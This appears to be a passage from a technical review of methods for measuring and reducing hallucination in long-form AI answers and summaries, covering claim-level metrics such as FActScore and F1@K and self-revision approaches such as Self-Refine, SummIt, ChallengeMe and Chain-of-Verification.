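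A model that criticises its own draft must also recognise generic writing as a fault. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites evidence that models acting as judges favour text they find easy to predict. It adds that tuning makes a model's writing more predictable but barely increases its preference for predictable text when it acts as a judge. Tuning may therefore not make the critic worse, but a critic that already favours predictable text is poor at detecting it. None of these experiments had a model criticise its own draft for being generic and then measured the revision.

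### Checking a long answer claim by claim

Accuracy in long answers is easier to measure. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) splits a text into atomic facts, short statements that each carry one piece of information. "Conservative MP Zac Goldsmith won his party's nomination" contains three: he is a Conservative, he is an MP, and he won the nomination. A checker compares each fact with a chosen source, and the score is the share of facts that the source supports.

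The study checked biographies of 183 people against Wikipedia. ChatGPT scored 58%, though that figure is now only of historical interest. Human checking cost about $4 per biography, so the study also introduced an automatic version, which later researchers widely adapted.

Min and colleagues warned that the score measures only precision, and that a model can raise it by stating fewer facts or declining to answer. In their data, errors were more common later in a biography, so a model could improve its score by stopping early. The method also gives every fact equal weight, so a wrong middle name lowers the score as much as a false claim of a murder conviction. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source successor, keeps this equal weighting.

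Recall, the share of relevant facts that an answer includes, would expose an answer that says too little. But nobody can list every fact that a good biography should contain. As *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) explains, Wei and colleagues got round this in 2024 by choosing a number K, the number of true claims a reader would want. Write S for the number of supported claims in an answer and N for the number of unsupported ones. Then:

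```
precision  =  S / (S + N)
recall@K   =  min(S / K, 1)
F1@K       =  2 · precision · recall@K / (precision + recall@K)
```

F1@K is zero if no claim is supported. It is a harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower of its two parts, so a high score requires both accuracy and detail, as *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes.

Suppose a draft makes 20 claims, 14 of them true. After a challenge, the revision makes 10 claims, 9 of them true. The table compares the draft and the revision at K = 20 and adds a hypothetical second revision.

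| Version | Claims | True | Precision | Recall@20 | F1@20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | 20 | 14 | 70% | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Revision that deletes claims | 10 | 9 | 90% | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Revision that makes false claims vaguer | 20 | 20 | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The first revision improves precision, cutting the hallucination rate from 30% to 10%. But the model deleted five true claims along with five false ones, and F1@20 fell from 0.70 to 0.60. A method can lower the hallucination rate by reducing the number of claims, so any evaluation of self-challenge should report both the share of claims that are true and the number of true claims left.

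The revision scores higher than the draft if K, the number of true claims the reader wants, is 11 or fewer, and lower if K is 12 or more. Rankings of real models shift in the same way. *HalluLens* (2025) quotes results from Wei and colleagues in which Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision of the models tested, 92.8%, but an F1@64 of only 73.5, compared with 95.0 for GPT-4 Turbo. With K at 178, GPT-4 Turbo's score fell to 66.4.

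The last row of the table shows a more serious weakness of F1@K. The model keeps its 14 true claims and replaces the 6 false ones with broader, true statements, such as "she was born in Europe". F1@K gives this answer a perfect score because it counts claims without measuring how informative each one is. *Beyond Precision* (2026) addresses part of the problem by retrieving documents on the question, extracting the important facts and checking how many the answer covers.

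### Measuring accuracy and detail together

An answer can get worse even as its precision and number of true claims both rise. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) trained a small Llama model with different rewards and counted true claims directly, because they considered K too arbitrary. The original model had a precision of 45.0% and made 23.5 true claims per answer. Rewarding both measures raised precision to 74.5% and true claims to 38.3 per answer. Yet a separate model used as a judge preferred the new answers to the original model's only 36.9% of the time. The trained model was padding its answers with general statements that were true but had little to do with the question. In an early run, when asked who Leon Wildes was, it said he was an immigration attorney and then listed facts about immigration law.

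Adding a reward for relevance raised the judge's preference to 51.8%, with precision at 67.1% and 32.8 true claims. These results come from training, not prompting, but a revision prompt for "more supported detail" could plausibly produce the same padding.

Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, measure how much each claim says. They ask how far it narrows down the possibilities:

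```
I(c)  =  1  −  log(number of entities that fit the claim) / log(number of entities of that kind)
```

Wikidata, a public database, lists 12,352,844 people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. "Born in London" therefore scores 0.39, "born in England" 0.28, and "is a person" zero. The database is incomplete, and scores based on it correlated at about 0.75 with scores from web research. The measure is therefore better for comparing methods than for judging a single sentence.

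One study tested a prompt very close to self-challenge. Five reasoning models, including GPT-5.2, wrote biographies and other long factual answers. The researchers then gave each model its answer back and told it to remove or rewrite anything it was not confident about, and to add nothing. They compared this with a more elaborate method of their own, in which the model splits its answer into claims and rates its confidence in each. For every doubtful claim, the model writes a series of broader versions, and the method keeps the most specific version that passes a set confidence threshold.

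At the same amount of retained information, the simple prompt left an error rate 11.2 percentage points higher than the elaborate method on biographies and 4.5 points higher on the other questions. The results varied by model. On the other questions, the simple prompt matched the elaborate method for GPT-5.2 and slightly beat it for one small model. After two rounds, the gaps grew to 20.2 and 17.7 points, which is what one would expect if the second round removed true details almost as readily as false ones. The figures show that the simple prompt lost more detail for the same accuracy, but they don't show that it failed to improve on the draft, because they only compare the two methods.

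Much of the advantage came from revising one claim at a time. When Goren and colleagues gave the model single claims, each with its confidence score, the results were nearly as good as with the full method. Making doubtful claims less specific worked better than deleting them, for every model on both sets of questions.

Naming a confidence level in the prompt hasn't worked well as a way to set the balance between detail and accuracy. Goren and colleagues tried thresholds of 10%, 50% and 90% with two models and found no consistent tradeoff between errors and detail. In *Factuality on Demand*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) told Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023, to include only information it was 90% confident about. The share of biographies that were at least 90% accurate fell from 5.5% to 3.8%. Training the model on answers stripped of their least certain facts raised that share to 12.6%.

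How much detail to give up for accuracy depends on the reader. In one of Goren and colleagues' examples, a small model's biography of the American footballer Darrius Heyward-Bey was 59% wrong. A strict threshold cut that to 18% but kept little more than a quarter of the information. Human and model judges generally preferred the method's cautious versions to the originals, so some loss of detail is acceptable. At the strictest settings, though, the method produces vague sentences that a challenge ought to remove, such as "At the end of his life, Cukor was an older adult," which ended one biography of the film director George Cukor.

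## Scoring a draft and rewriting it: the ChallengeMe framework

Deng and colleagues introduced ChallengeMe, a framework that scores and rewrites summaries, in February 2025. Self-Refine and a summarising system called SummIt had already used revision over several rounds in 2023, although Deng and colleagues present it as a departure from existing prompting methods. Both earlier systems were also tested more thoroughly, so their results are a useful guide to what ChallengeMe could plausibly achieve.

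### Self-Refine

Madaan and colleagues tested Self-Refine on seven tasks: replying in a conversation, inventing acronyms, rewriting a review to express the opposite opinion, writing a sentence that uses 20 to 30 given words, making programs faster, making programs easier to read, and solving maths problems. None of these tasks is summarisation or measures hallucination.

GPT-4 improved on all seven tasks, but by very different amounts. Its score on the given-words task rose from 15.0% to 45.0%, the share of programs it made faster rose from 27.3% to 36.0%, and its maths score rose from 92.9% to 93.1%. Madaan and colleagues report an average gain of about 20 percentage points, partly because of how they counted gains. In the conversation task, judges preferred GPT-4's revised reply in 74.6% of comparisons and its draft in the other 25.4%. The reported gain is the difference, 49.2 points, although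 the revised replies won only 24.6 points more often than the 50% expected if judges had no overall preference.

The maths result is probably the best guide to hallucination because a maths answer, like a date in a biography, is either right or wrong, whereas an acronym only has to please a judge. ChatGPT got about a quarter of the maths problems wrong, yet its feedback on 94% of all the problems was that everything looked good. The gain exceeded 5 points when an external source told the model whether its answer was wrong.

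Madaan and colleagues also varied how specific the challenge was. On the review task, ChatGPT scored 43.2% when the criticism pointed to particular phrases, 31.2% when it was general advice, and zero when there was no criticism. The differences were smaller on the other two tasks. For program speed, the scores were 27.5%, 26.0% and 24.8%. They then examined 35 failures on maths and programming and traced nearly all of them to the challenge step. In 33% of cases the criticism misidentified where the error was, and in 61% it suggested the wrong fix. The other 6% came from revisions that mishandled good advice.

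### SummIt

Zhang, Liu and Zhang (2023), in *SummIt*, used one copy of ChatGPT to write summaries and another to evaluate them. The evaluator scores each summary and requests edits from a list of five options: add information, remove information, rephrase information, shorten the summary, or leave it unchanged. They ran this loop on 1,000 news articles from each of two datasets, CNN/Daily Mail and XSum.

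On CNN/Daily Mail, whether the summaries improved depends on the measure. ROUGE-1, which counts the words a summary shares with one written by a person, fell from 39.4 to 36.5 out of 100. The ChatGPT evaluator's score rose from 3.46 to 4.33 out of 5, but this is weak evidence because the edits followed that evaluator's feedback. People's choices are more informative. Shown summaries from five systems, they picked SummIt's 52% of the time and plain ChatGPT's 34%. On XSum, the figures were 38% and 24%. Their ratings for consistency rose much less, from 4.01 to 4.12 on CNN/Daily Mail and from 3.93 to 4.05 on XSum.

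The loop seemed to make summaries more faithful. Zhang and colleagues tested it on XSum with FactCC and DAE, two trained models that compare a summary with its article. The FactCC score rose from 28 to 36 and the DAE score from 10 to 33. Another method did far better without the loop, scoring 52 and 94. In that method, a program extracted simple facts from the article, each consisting of a subject, a relation and an object, and ChatGPT used them to guide its summary. When the researchers added the loop to this method, the ChatGPT evaluator's score rose from 3.85 to 4.95, even though the revised summaries were less faithful by FactCC and DAE, whose scores fell to 47 and 90.

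Human annotators found a related problem, which Zhang and colleagues call over-correction. About 90% of the edits followed the evaluator's advice, but after two or more rounds the annotators considered only 50% to 60% of them improvements. In one example, the advice made a summary vaguer. The summary, about winter pressure on Welsh hospitals, said that two hospitals, in Swansea and Bridgend, had cancelled some operations until after Christmas. The evaluator suggested removing the specific hospitals to save space, and the next version said only that "some surgical procedures" had been cancelled.

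SummIt gives the writer and the evaluator separate prompts. *Prompt Chaining or Stepwise Prompt?* (2024) supports that choice. Separate prompts for drafting, criticism and revision won 77 of 100 comparisons with a single prompt for all three. The single prompt often produced weaker first drafts, perhaps because it had already told the model to revise them. Comparing a revision with such a draft therefore overstates the gain from revising. The fair comparison is with a summary the same model writes from a prompt that doesn't mention revision.

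### How ChallengeMe works

ChallengeMe starts with the instruction "Summarize the following text to highlight key points", with a word limit and a request for concise, formal language. A second prompt, the inspector, scores the summary from 1 to 10 on seven dimensions: consistency, coherence, relevance, fluency, readability, naturalness and factuality. If a score falls below a threshold, the generator receives a fixed instruction for that dimension and rewrites the summary. The loop ends when every score reaches the threshold.

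Deng and colleagues give details for only three of the seven dimensions:

| Dimension | How the inspector scores it | Instruction after a low score |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency | Average over the sentences | "Rewrite the summary with more natural sentence structures." |
| Consistency | Words shared with the source, divided by the length of the source | "Ensure all key points are included in the summary." |
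| Naturalness | Average over the sentences | Make the language more natural and concise |
| Coherence, relevance, readability, factuality | No formula | None |

They offer the three as examples, so instructions for the other four may exist. But their formal rule for accepting a summary checks only fluency, consistency and naturalness, so a summary could get 2 out of 10 for factuality and still pass.

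Two of the three instructions are about style and the third is to add content, so none of them is to remove an unsupported claim. They also don't identify the sentence at fault, so they resemble the general advice that worked less well in Self-Refine than criticism of particular phrases did.

Specificity isn't one of the seven dimensions, although Deng and colleagues name non-specific content as one of the problems they set out to solve. To support the claim that language models produce such content, they cite a 2012 haematology article about "non-specific reversal agents" for anticoagulants. The closest match to specificity is the request for key points, which could bring back a missing detail, but the request for conciseness could equally delete one, as happened to Swansea and Bridgend.

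It is also hard to tell exactly which prompts the ChallengeMe paper used. Its section on the formation of prompts describes a different task, in which a model writes plans that consider the needs of people, animals and objects, and a second model scores those plans against a benchmark plan. That task has no obvious connection with summarising news or legislation.

### The consistency score

The consistency formula is the only one of the three that compares the summary with its source:

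```
consistency  =  |S ∩ T| / |T|
```

The consistency score divides the number of words that the summary S shares with the source text T by the number of words in T. A 60-word summary of a 600-word article can therefore score at most 60/600, or 0.1, even if it is copied word for word from the article. CNN/Daily Mail articles average 766 words and their human-written summaries average 58, so the typical maximum is about 0.08.

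Deng and colleagues set a threshold of 7 out of 10 but don't explain how to convert the fraction to that scale. If they multiplied the fraction by ten, a summary of the 600-word article would need to contain 420 of its words to pass. No real summary could pass, so the loop would never end. The inspector presumably scored consistency without using the formula. If so, the results depend on a scoring prompt whose wording the paper doesn't include.

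Taken literally, the formula also does not penalize false sentences. The denominator depends only on the source, so adding text to the summary can never lower the score. Suppose a summary of the article about Zac Goldsmith contains 45 of the article's 600 words, for a score of 0.075. The model then adds the false sentence "Sadiq Khan has withdrawn from the race for mayor". If five of those words appear in the article and were not yet in the summary, the score rises to 50/600, or 0.083.

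Dividing by the length of the summary instead would penalise words that the source lacks, such as "Goldwin". It would still miss "Labour's candidate", because a journalist writing about the election would use both words. Counting words cannot detect an error in how they are combined. The claim-level scores in the previous section avoid this problem because they check whole statements.

### ROUGE, BLEU and BERTScore

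Deng and colleagues evaluated the finished summaries with automatic measures that compare each one with a reference summary, usually written by a person. The most common are the ROUGE measures. ROUGE-1 counts single words that appear in both texts, ROUGE-2 counts pairs of adjacent words, and so on up to ROUGE-5. Dividing the number of matches by the length of the summary gives precision, dividing it by the length of the reference gives recall, and researchers usually report the harmonic mean of the two. ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that occurs in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed.

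BLEU comes from machine translation. It multiplies the precisions for sequences of one, two, three and four words, takes the fourth root, and reduces the result if the text is shorter than the reference.

These measures depend heavily on wording. The table scores two summaries, counting only exact matches with the reference "Zac Goldsmith has won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London."

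| Summary | True? | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zac Goldsmith has lost the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. | No | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| The Conservatives have picked Zac Goldsmith to run for London mayor. | Yes | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0 |

The false summary matches 10 of the 11 words, so it scores much higher than the true one. In a longer summary, a single wrong word makes even less difference. If the summary and reference are both 60 words long, changing one word moves ROUGE-1 by at most 1/60, or about 0.017. Often a false word doesn't lower the score at all, because the word it replaces had no match in the reference either. Summaries of CNN/Daily Mail articles typically score around 0.3, so about two-thirds of their words have no match.

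BERTScore penalizes rewording less. A language model called BERT turns every word into an embedding that depends on the surrounding sentence. BERTScore then pairs each word in the summary with the most similar word in the reference and averages the similarities to get precision. It calculates recall the same way, starting from the words in the reference. "Picked" therefore gets some credit for resembling "won". But some opposites also get credit, such as "lost" for "won", because the two words occur in similar sentences.

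None of these measures uses the source article, so a true detail that the reference omits scores no better than an invented one. A vague sentence usually lowers the score because it matches few words in the reference, but so does a precise sentence about something else. The measures can show that a summary resembles what a person wrote, which is some evidence of quality, but they can't show that a loop has reduced hallucination or made the text more specific.

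### Results on three datasets

Deng and colleagues compared ChallengeMe with GPT-4o, Claude, Zhipu AI, Doubao and Mistral-7b, each used without the loop. They took texts from CNN/Daily Mail, BillSum (American legislation) and a collection of scientific papers on arXiv. Each cell below gives ChallengeMe's score first, then the best score from a plain model.

| Measure | CNN/Daily Mail | BillSum | arXiv papers |
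|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.3188 v 0.3157 (Claude) | 0.4948 v 0.4980 (Mistral-7b) | 0.4575 v 0.4449 (Claude) |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.1290 v 0.1163 (Zhipu) | 0.2330 v 0.2523 (Mistral-7b) | 0.1659 v 0.1644 (Claude) |
| ROUGE-L | 0.1909 v 0.1968 (Zhipu) | 0.3323 v 0.4043 (Zhipu) | 0.2363 v 0.2486 (Claude) |
| BLEU | 0.0297 v 0.0294 (Zhipu) | 0.1426 v 0.1823 (Zhipu) | 0.0526 v 0.0523 (Zhipu) |
| BERTScore | 0.8704 v 0.8653 (Doubao) | 0.8894 v 0.8804 (Mistral-7b) | 0.8394 v 0.8481 (Doubao) |

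Including the measures left out here, ChallengeMe comes first in 11 of the 27 comparisons, more than any single plain model (Zhipu has eight and Mistral-7b six). These results are respectable, but the margins are often tiny. The ROUGE-1 lead on CNN/Daily Mail is 0.0031, or about a fifth of a word in a 60-word summary. Deng and colleagues report neither a margin of error nor the number of documents they tested, so readers can't tell whether a gap this small is more than chance.

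In their tables, Zhipu has a higher BLEU score than ChallengeMe on BillSum, and Doubao has a higher BERTScore on the arXiv papers, but they write that ChallengeMe has the best score in both cases.

A more serious problem is that the ChallengeMe paper doesn't name the model that runs inside the loop. Measuring what the loop adds requires comparing its summaries with the same model's unrevised ones. If ChallengeMe runs on Mistral-7b, the loop raised ROUGE-1 by 0.0505 on CNN/Daily Mail and lowered it by 0.0032 on BillSum. If it runs on Claude, the loop raised the scores by 0.0031 and 0.0601. It could also run on a sixth model that is better or worse at summarising than the five plain models. The paper also doesn't state whether the plain models received the same word limit, and a summary's length affects its ROUGE score.

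### The threshold

The method section sets the threshold at 7, but the experiments use 8.0, 8.2, 8.4, 8.6 and 8.8. On CNN/Daily Mail, ROUGE-1 rises with each step:

```
threshold   8.0      8.2      8.4      8.6      8.8
ROUGE-1     0.2647   0.2710   0.2892   0.2914   0.3188
```

At a threshold of 8.0, ChallengeMe scores below all five plain models, the weakest of which is Mistral-7b at 0.2683. At 8.6 it still scores below four of them. It leads on this dataset only at the last setting. On the other two datasets, it ranks in the middle of the plain models at 8.0.

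Deng and colleagues chose 8.8 from five settings because it gave the best results on the data they report. This favours the loop in comparisons with models that were not tuned this way. The usual remedy is to choose settings on separate examples, as Zhang and colleagues did for SummIt when they refined the prompts on 50 articles kept for the purpose.

They also write that performance stabilises above 8.8, but their tables include no higher threshold. Of the four steps between thresholds, the one from 8.6 to 8.8 changes performance the most on both CNN/Daily Mail and BillSum, so there is no sign of levelling off. Some of the thresholds may also be equivalent. If the inspector gives a summary a whole number on each dimension, then 8.2, 8.4, 8.6 and 8.8 all require a 9, and the differences between their results must come from chance. Averaging over sentences can produce fractions, so the comparison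 might still be valid for fluency and naturalness.

### Human ratings

The best evidence for ChallengeMe is its human ratings. Raters scored the quality of summaries on a seven-point scale, and at a threshold of 8.8 they preferred ChallengeMe's on all three datasets: 6.2 against 5.2 for the best plain model on CNN/Daily Mail, 5.9 against 4.8 on BillSum and 5.9 against 4.7 on the arXiv papers. These leads are much larger than any in the automatic scores, and they depend less on the threshold. On CNN/Daily Mail, raters gave ChallengeMe 5.8 at a threshold of 8.0, more than any plain model, even though its ROUGE-1 score there was the lowest of all. SummIt also had lower ROUGE scores, but readers liked its summaries more.

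The reporting is careless, however. Deng and colleagues mention 30 participants in their introduction but 19 when describing the experiment. They report 5.9 for the arXiv papers in their table but 6.9 in the text. They don't state how many summaries each person read or whether the raters knew which system had produced them.

Even if the ratings are sound, they measure overall quality. A reader can give a high mark to a well-written summary that contains a false date, especially without checking the source. Two of the three known rewrite instructions are to improve style, so style is a likely reason for the preference.

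### Later loops that check faithfulness

No one appears to have published a replication of ChallengeMe, but other researchers have built similar systems. The closest is *LLM-ReSum* (2026), in which a model scores a summary on several dimensions and gives a reason for each score. The revision prompt then includes feedback on any dimension that scored below the threshold. The main improvement on ChallengeMe's fixed instructions is that these reasons can refer to the specific summary. *LongSumEval* (2026) instead turns the results of question-answering checks into instructions for the rewrite.

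*AgenticSum* (2026), which summarizes medical records, narrows the challenge further. A detector marks each span of the summary that the record does not support, or that the model wrote with little attention to the record, and the revision repairs only those spans. *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (2026) describes a loop that continues until a detector finds no more hallucinations or a set number of rounds has passed. *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (2026) adds external feedback. A model uses retrieved evidence to write a diagnosis and a correction for each doubtful claim, and is then prompted to change only the flagged words. Restricting edits this way should reduce over-correction.

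In *MAMM-Refine*, Wan, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured how much the challenge step contributes to faithfulness. They used several methods to revise existing summaries from three datasets, then scored every sentence with MiniCheck, a model trained to judge whether a document supports a statement. The table gives the average score out of 100.

| Method | MediaSum | MeetingBank | UltraChat |
|---|---|---|---|
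| Original summaries | 74.4 | 82.1 | 77.6 |
| GPT-4o rewrites the summary directly | 77.6 | 76.9 | 75.8 |
| GPT-4o writes a critique, then rewrites | 78.9 | 85.1 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4o flags sentences, criticises them, then rewrites | 79.2 | 86.6 | 80.5 |

Asking for an improved summary without a critique made summaries less faithful on two of the three datasets, while including a critique made them more faithful on all three. ChallengeMe's fixed instructions never point out where an error is, so they are closer to asking without a critique. The gains from a critique are modest, though, and many of the original summaries came from other systems, so GPT-4o was not always correcting its own work. Wan and colleagues got slightly higher scores (82.4, 87.4 and 81.5) by having GPT-4o and Claude work together.

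Revising a summary for one quality can damage another. In *ReFeed*, Yun, Oh and colleagues (2025) had a small Llama model revise summaries using feedback on faithfulness, completeness (how many of the key facts the summary covers) or conciseness. A second model graded the results. The original summaries scored 78.0 for faithfulness, 46.4 for completeness and 76.4 for conciseness. Feedback on conciseness alone raised conciseness to 86.3 but lowered completeness to 44.2. Faithfulness also fell, to 76.7, a drop small enough to be chance. But feedback on completeness alone raised both completeness, to 62.0, and faithfulness, to 80.4, which was almost as high as with feedback on faithfulness itself (80.7).

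This is mildly encouraging for ChallengeMe, since its consistency instruction also includes a request for key points. But the feedback from Yun and colleagues listed the missing facts, while in ChallengeMe the model has to find them itself. When the model handled the three qualities one after another, the last one tended to benefit most. With better feedback, completeness reached 63.2 when it came last but only 55.3 when conciseness did. Putting all the feedback in a single prompt reduced this effect, which suggests that a loop should address multiple failed dimensions together.

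The most recent evidence involves much stronger models and human judges. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5 on 120 documents from five datasets. Each model received its draft and the source, and was told to find factual errors, missing key claims and unjustified statements, then revise the draft. Three people rated each summary alongside one written by a person. On faithfulness, the human-written summaries beat the models' ordinary summaries in 68% of comparisons and their revised ones in 64%. On informativeness, the figures were 71% and 69%.

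These shifts favour self-challenge, but with 120 documents they may be due to chance. Liu and colleagues got about the same result without any revision by telling the models to list the three to five most important claims, with supporting evidence, before writing the summary. Human-written summaries then won 65% of comparisons on faithfulness and 66% on informativeness. In SummIt, giving the model a list of facts at the start worked better than having it revise a finished draft.

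## Checking claims one at a time

Other methods split a draft into separate claims and test each one, instead of scoring a whole summary. Goren and colleagues' results favoured this approach. Some methods use the model's own answers to questions about the claims, while others look the answers up. A few experiments have tried both, which helps separate the effect of asking the questions from the effect of the evidence found.

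### Chain-of-Verification

In *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023) asked Llama 65B, an open model from early 2023, for lists of people, such as politicians born in Boston. Only about 17% of the names it gave were right. When they asked it about each name separately, about 70% of its answers were right.

Chain-of-Verification uses this difference by having the model answer separate checking questions about its draft, then revise the draft to match the answers. In one example, a draft list of politicians born in New York included Hillary Clinton. When asked separately where she was born, the model answered Chicago, and it left her out of the revised list. The model had no search engine or database.

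Dhuliawala and colleagues tried four ways of answering the questions. In the joint version, the model writes the questions and answers together, with the draft in the prompt. The two-step version moves the answers to a new prompt that contains the questions but not the draft. The factored version gives each question its own prompt, so a wrong answer to one can't affect the next. Factor-and-revise adds a step in which the model compares each new answer with the draft and judges whether they agree. The model then uses those judgements to revise the draft.

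Hiding the draft matters because a language model produces likely continuations, and a claim that appears once in a text is likely to appear again. If the prompt includes the claim that Clinton was born in New York, "New York" becomes a more probable answer when the model is asked where she was born. Without the draft, the answer depends only on the question and the model's weights. A yes-or-no question partly brings the problem back, because it contains the claim. On a harder list task, factored checking reached a precision of 22% with open questions and 19% with yes-or-no questions. In a few examples with ChatGPT, the model tended to agree with the claim in a yes-or-no question.

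### How many facts survived

On 56 list questions built from Wikidata, the two-step version raised precision from 17% to 36%. Wrong names fell from 2.95 to 0.68 per list, but right names also fell, from 0.59 to 0.38. Dhuliawala and colleagues call that loss relatively small, although it is more than a third of the right names. A check that is right 70% of the time would be expected to cause about the same loss, since it would reject three in ten right names.

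The results were better on 418 questions with several short answers, such as who invented the printing press and in what year. With factored checking, precision rose from 40% to 50% and recall from 38% to 46%. Because both rose by similar proportions, the model must have given about as many answers as before and replaced some wrong answers with right ones instead of only deleting them.

The researchers scored the biographies with FActScore, the share of facts that are supported. The last two columns are approximate because they multiply that score by the average number of facts.

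| Version | FActScore | Facts per biography | True | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 65B without checking | 55.9% | 16.6 | 9.3 | 7.3 |
| Joint | 60.8% | 12.8 | 7.8 | 5.0 |
| Factored | 63.7% | 11.7 | 7.5 | 4.2 |
| Factor-and-revise | 71.4% | 12.3 | 8.8 | 3.5 |

Factor-and-revise removed about half of the false facts and only about one true fact in twenty. Its biographies also score higher than the unchecked ones on F1@K, a measure that rewards detail, unless the reader wants more than about 60 true claims. Moving from joint to factored checking, which hides the draft, added 2.9 points, and the explicit comparison added another 7.7.

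The comparison can raise false alarms, as one of the paper's examples shows. A draft states that the Mexican-American War followed the US annexation of Texas in 1845. The checking question is when Texas seceded from Mexico, and the answer is 1836. Dhuliawala and colleagues write that the model should detect an inconsistency, but both dates are right, because Texas declared independence in 1836 and joined the United States in 1845.

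### Writing the same sentence twice

Another way to test a claim is to have the model state it again and check whether the two versions conflict. *Self-contradictory Hallucinations of LLMs* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2023) did this for every sentence in a set of encyclopedia-style descriptions.

ChatGPT wrote in one description that the computer scientist William T. Freeman was born on August 15, 1955, in the United States. A small program reduced the sentence to a subject, a relation and an object. The next prompt contained the text before that sentence and the fragment "He; was born", with the object left blank. This keeps the topic the same without revealing the earlier answer. ChatGPT filled the gap with 1960. Another prompt contained both sentences and an instruction to explain whether they conflicted, then conclude with yes or no. They did, so ChatGPT was then told to remove the conflicting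 information and keep the rest, which gave "William T. Freeman was born in the United States." The procedure goes through the whole text three times and deletes any sentence that still conflicts.

Two contradictory sentences can't both be true, so a contradiction exposes an error without any outside source. But both can be false, as they were here, since Freeman was born in 1957. Both sentences were false in 63.1% of ChatGPT's contradictions.

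In descriptions of 30 subjects, 17.7% of ChatGPT's sentences and 15.7% of GPT-4's contradicted a second version produced only for the test. A reader would not see these contradictions, because the second version is not in the original text. When ChatGPT was used to detect contradictions in text from four models, its F1 score was around 80%. On its own text, 84.2% of the contradictions it reported were real, and it found 83.2% of those that human annotators had identified. The revisions removed 89.5% of the contradictions from ChatGPT's text and 76.3% from GPT-4's.

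Mündler and colleagues report that the revised texts kept about 100% of their informative facts (100.8% for ChatGPT and 99.9% for GPT-4). But their measure counts a sentence as informative if it triggers no contradiction. "Freeman was born in the United States" counts in full, although the revision removed its date, and so does a false sentence that the model repeats consistently. The measure can't show whether the text became vaguer, and the Freeman example suggests that it sometimes did. Detection alone also used about 79 times as many tokens as writing the description.

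Its main advantage over searching is that it works even when a search finds no evidence for or against a claim. The annotators could not settle 35.2% of ChatGPT's contradictions using Wikipedia or the web.

### Disagreement as a warning sign

*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) uses the same idea to detect errors but doesn't repair them. The model generates 20 more passages from the original prompt. For each sentence in the first passage, a model checks whether each new passage supports it, and the sentence's score is the share of new passages that don't. If 15 of the 20 don't support a sentence giving a date of birth, the sentence scores 0.75 and the date is probably invented.

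The SelfCheckGPT paper tested its method on 1,908 sentences written by GPT-3, an older OpenAI model. Of these, 73% contained an error. The paper measured how well the method found the faulty sentences by the area under the precision-recall curve, on which random guessing would score 73.0. SelfCheckGPT scored 93.4, while methods based on GPT-3's token probabilities scored at most 87.5.

Free text makes this kind of comparison harder, because two answers can differ in wording and mean the same thing. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sort the answers by meaning first. They sample ten answers to a question and put two in the same cluster if each implies the other. In its simpler form, where p(C) is the share of answers in cluster C, semantic entropy is:

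```
SE  =  −  Σ  p(C) · log p(C)
```

If all ten answers mean the same thing, the entropy is zero. In one of the paper's examples, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gave the correct target, KRAS G12C, and sometimes KRAS G12D. An even split between the two would give an entropy of 0.69, and ten answers with different meanings would give 2.30. High entropy is a reason to search for the answer or to abstain.

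Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer scores higher than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Entropy computed from the exact wording reached 0.69. For biographies by GPT-4, Farquhar and colleagues turned each claim into questions, much as in factored Chain-of-Verification, and sampled new answers. This method detected errors better than asking the model whether each claim was likely to be true.

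All these methods miss errors that the model repeats every time, such as popular misconceptions. Farquhar and colleagues therefore limit their claims to "confabulations", meaning wrong answers that change from one attempt to the next.

Models may repeat the same error less often on obscure facts than one would fear. In *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026) found that when models got the formulas of rare compounds wrong, eight samples usually disagreed, and the disagreement caught 86% of the errors. They had expected models to repeat the same wrong formula. The result fits the birthday argument, in which a model's guesses vary when a fact was absent from its training data.

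Disagreement between samples can also flag correct answers. When Polat and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 for formation energies (the energy change when a compound forms from its elements), its values varied so much between samples that the test flagged 94% of its right answers. A system that abstains whenever an answer is flagged will therefore withhold a lot of correct information. *Do I Really Know?* (2026), a paper on training models to check their own facts, reports that two existing methods, one of them based on consistency, reduced wrong answers mainly by abstaining, and that right answers fell substantially too.

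### A medical loop without outside evidence

Ji, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Mitigating Hallucination in Large Language Models via Self-Reflection*, check the facts before the model writes its answer. The model first writes a passage of background knowledge on a medical question. If the passage's factuality score is below a threshold, the model receives the score and an instruction to make the passage more factual. It then answers from the passage and revises the answer in a similar loop until the two are consistent. If the answer fails a final test of whether it addresses the question, the process starts again.

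The factuality score is the log-probability that the model assigns to the passage after a prompt for verifiable and objective knowledge. It measures how likely the text is under the model, so a common misconception could score well.

Human annotators found modest gains on questions from PubMedQA, a set based on biomedical papers. The share of ChatGPT's sentences that were false or impossible to verify fell from 8.06% to 6.33%. For Vicuna, a small open model, it fell from 8.69% to 7.38%. The loop also cut the share of Vicuna's answers that strayed from the question from 6.04% to 2.00%, but ChatGPT's share barely changed, from 18.00% to 17.33%. Annotators could mark a sentence as generic if it made no statement to judge. The main results leave out that category, so they don't show whether the loop replaced some false sentences with generic ones.

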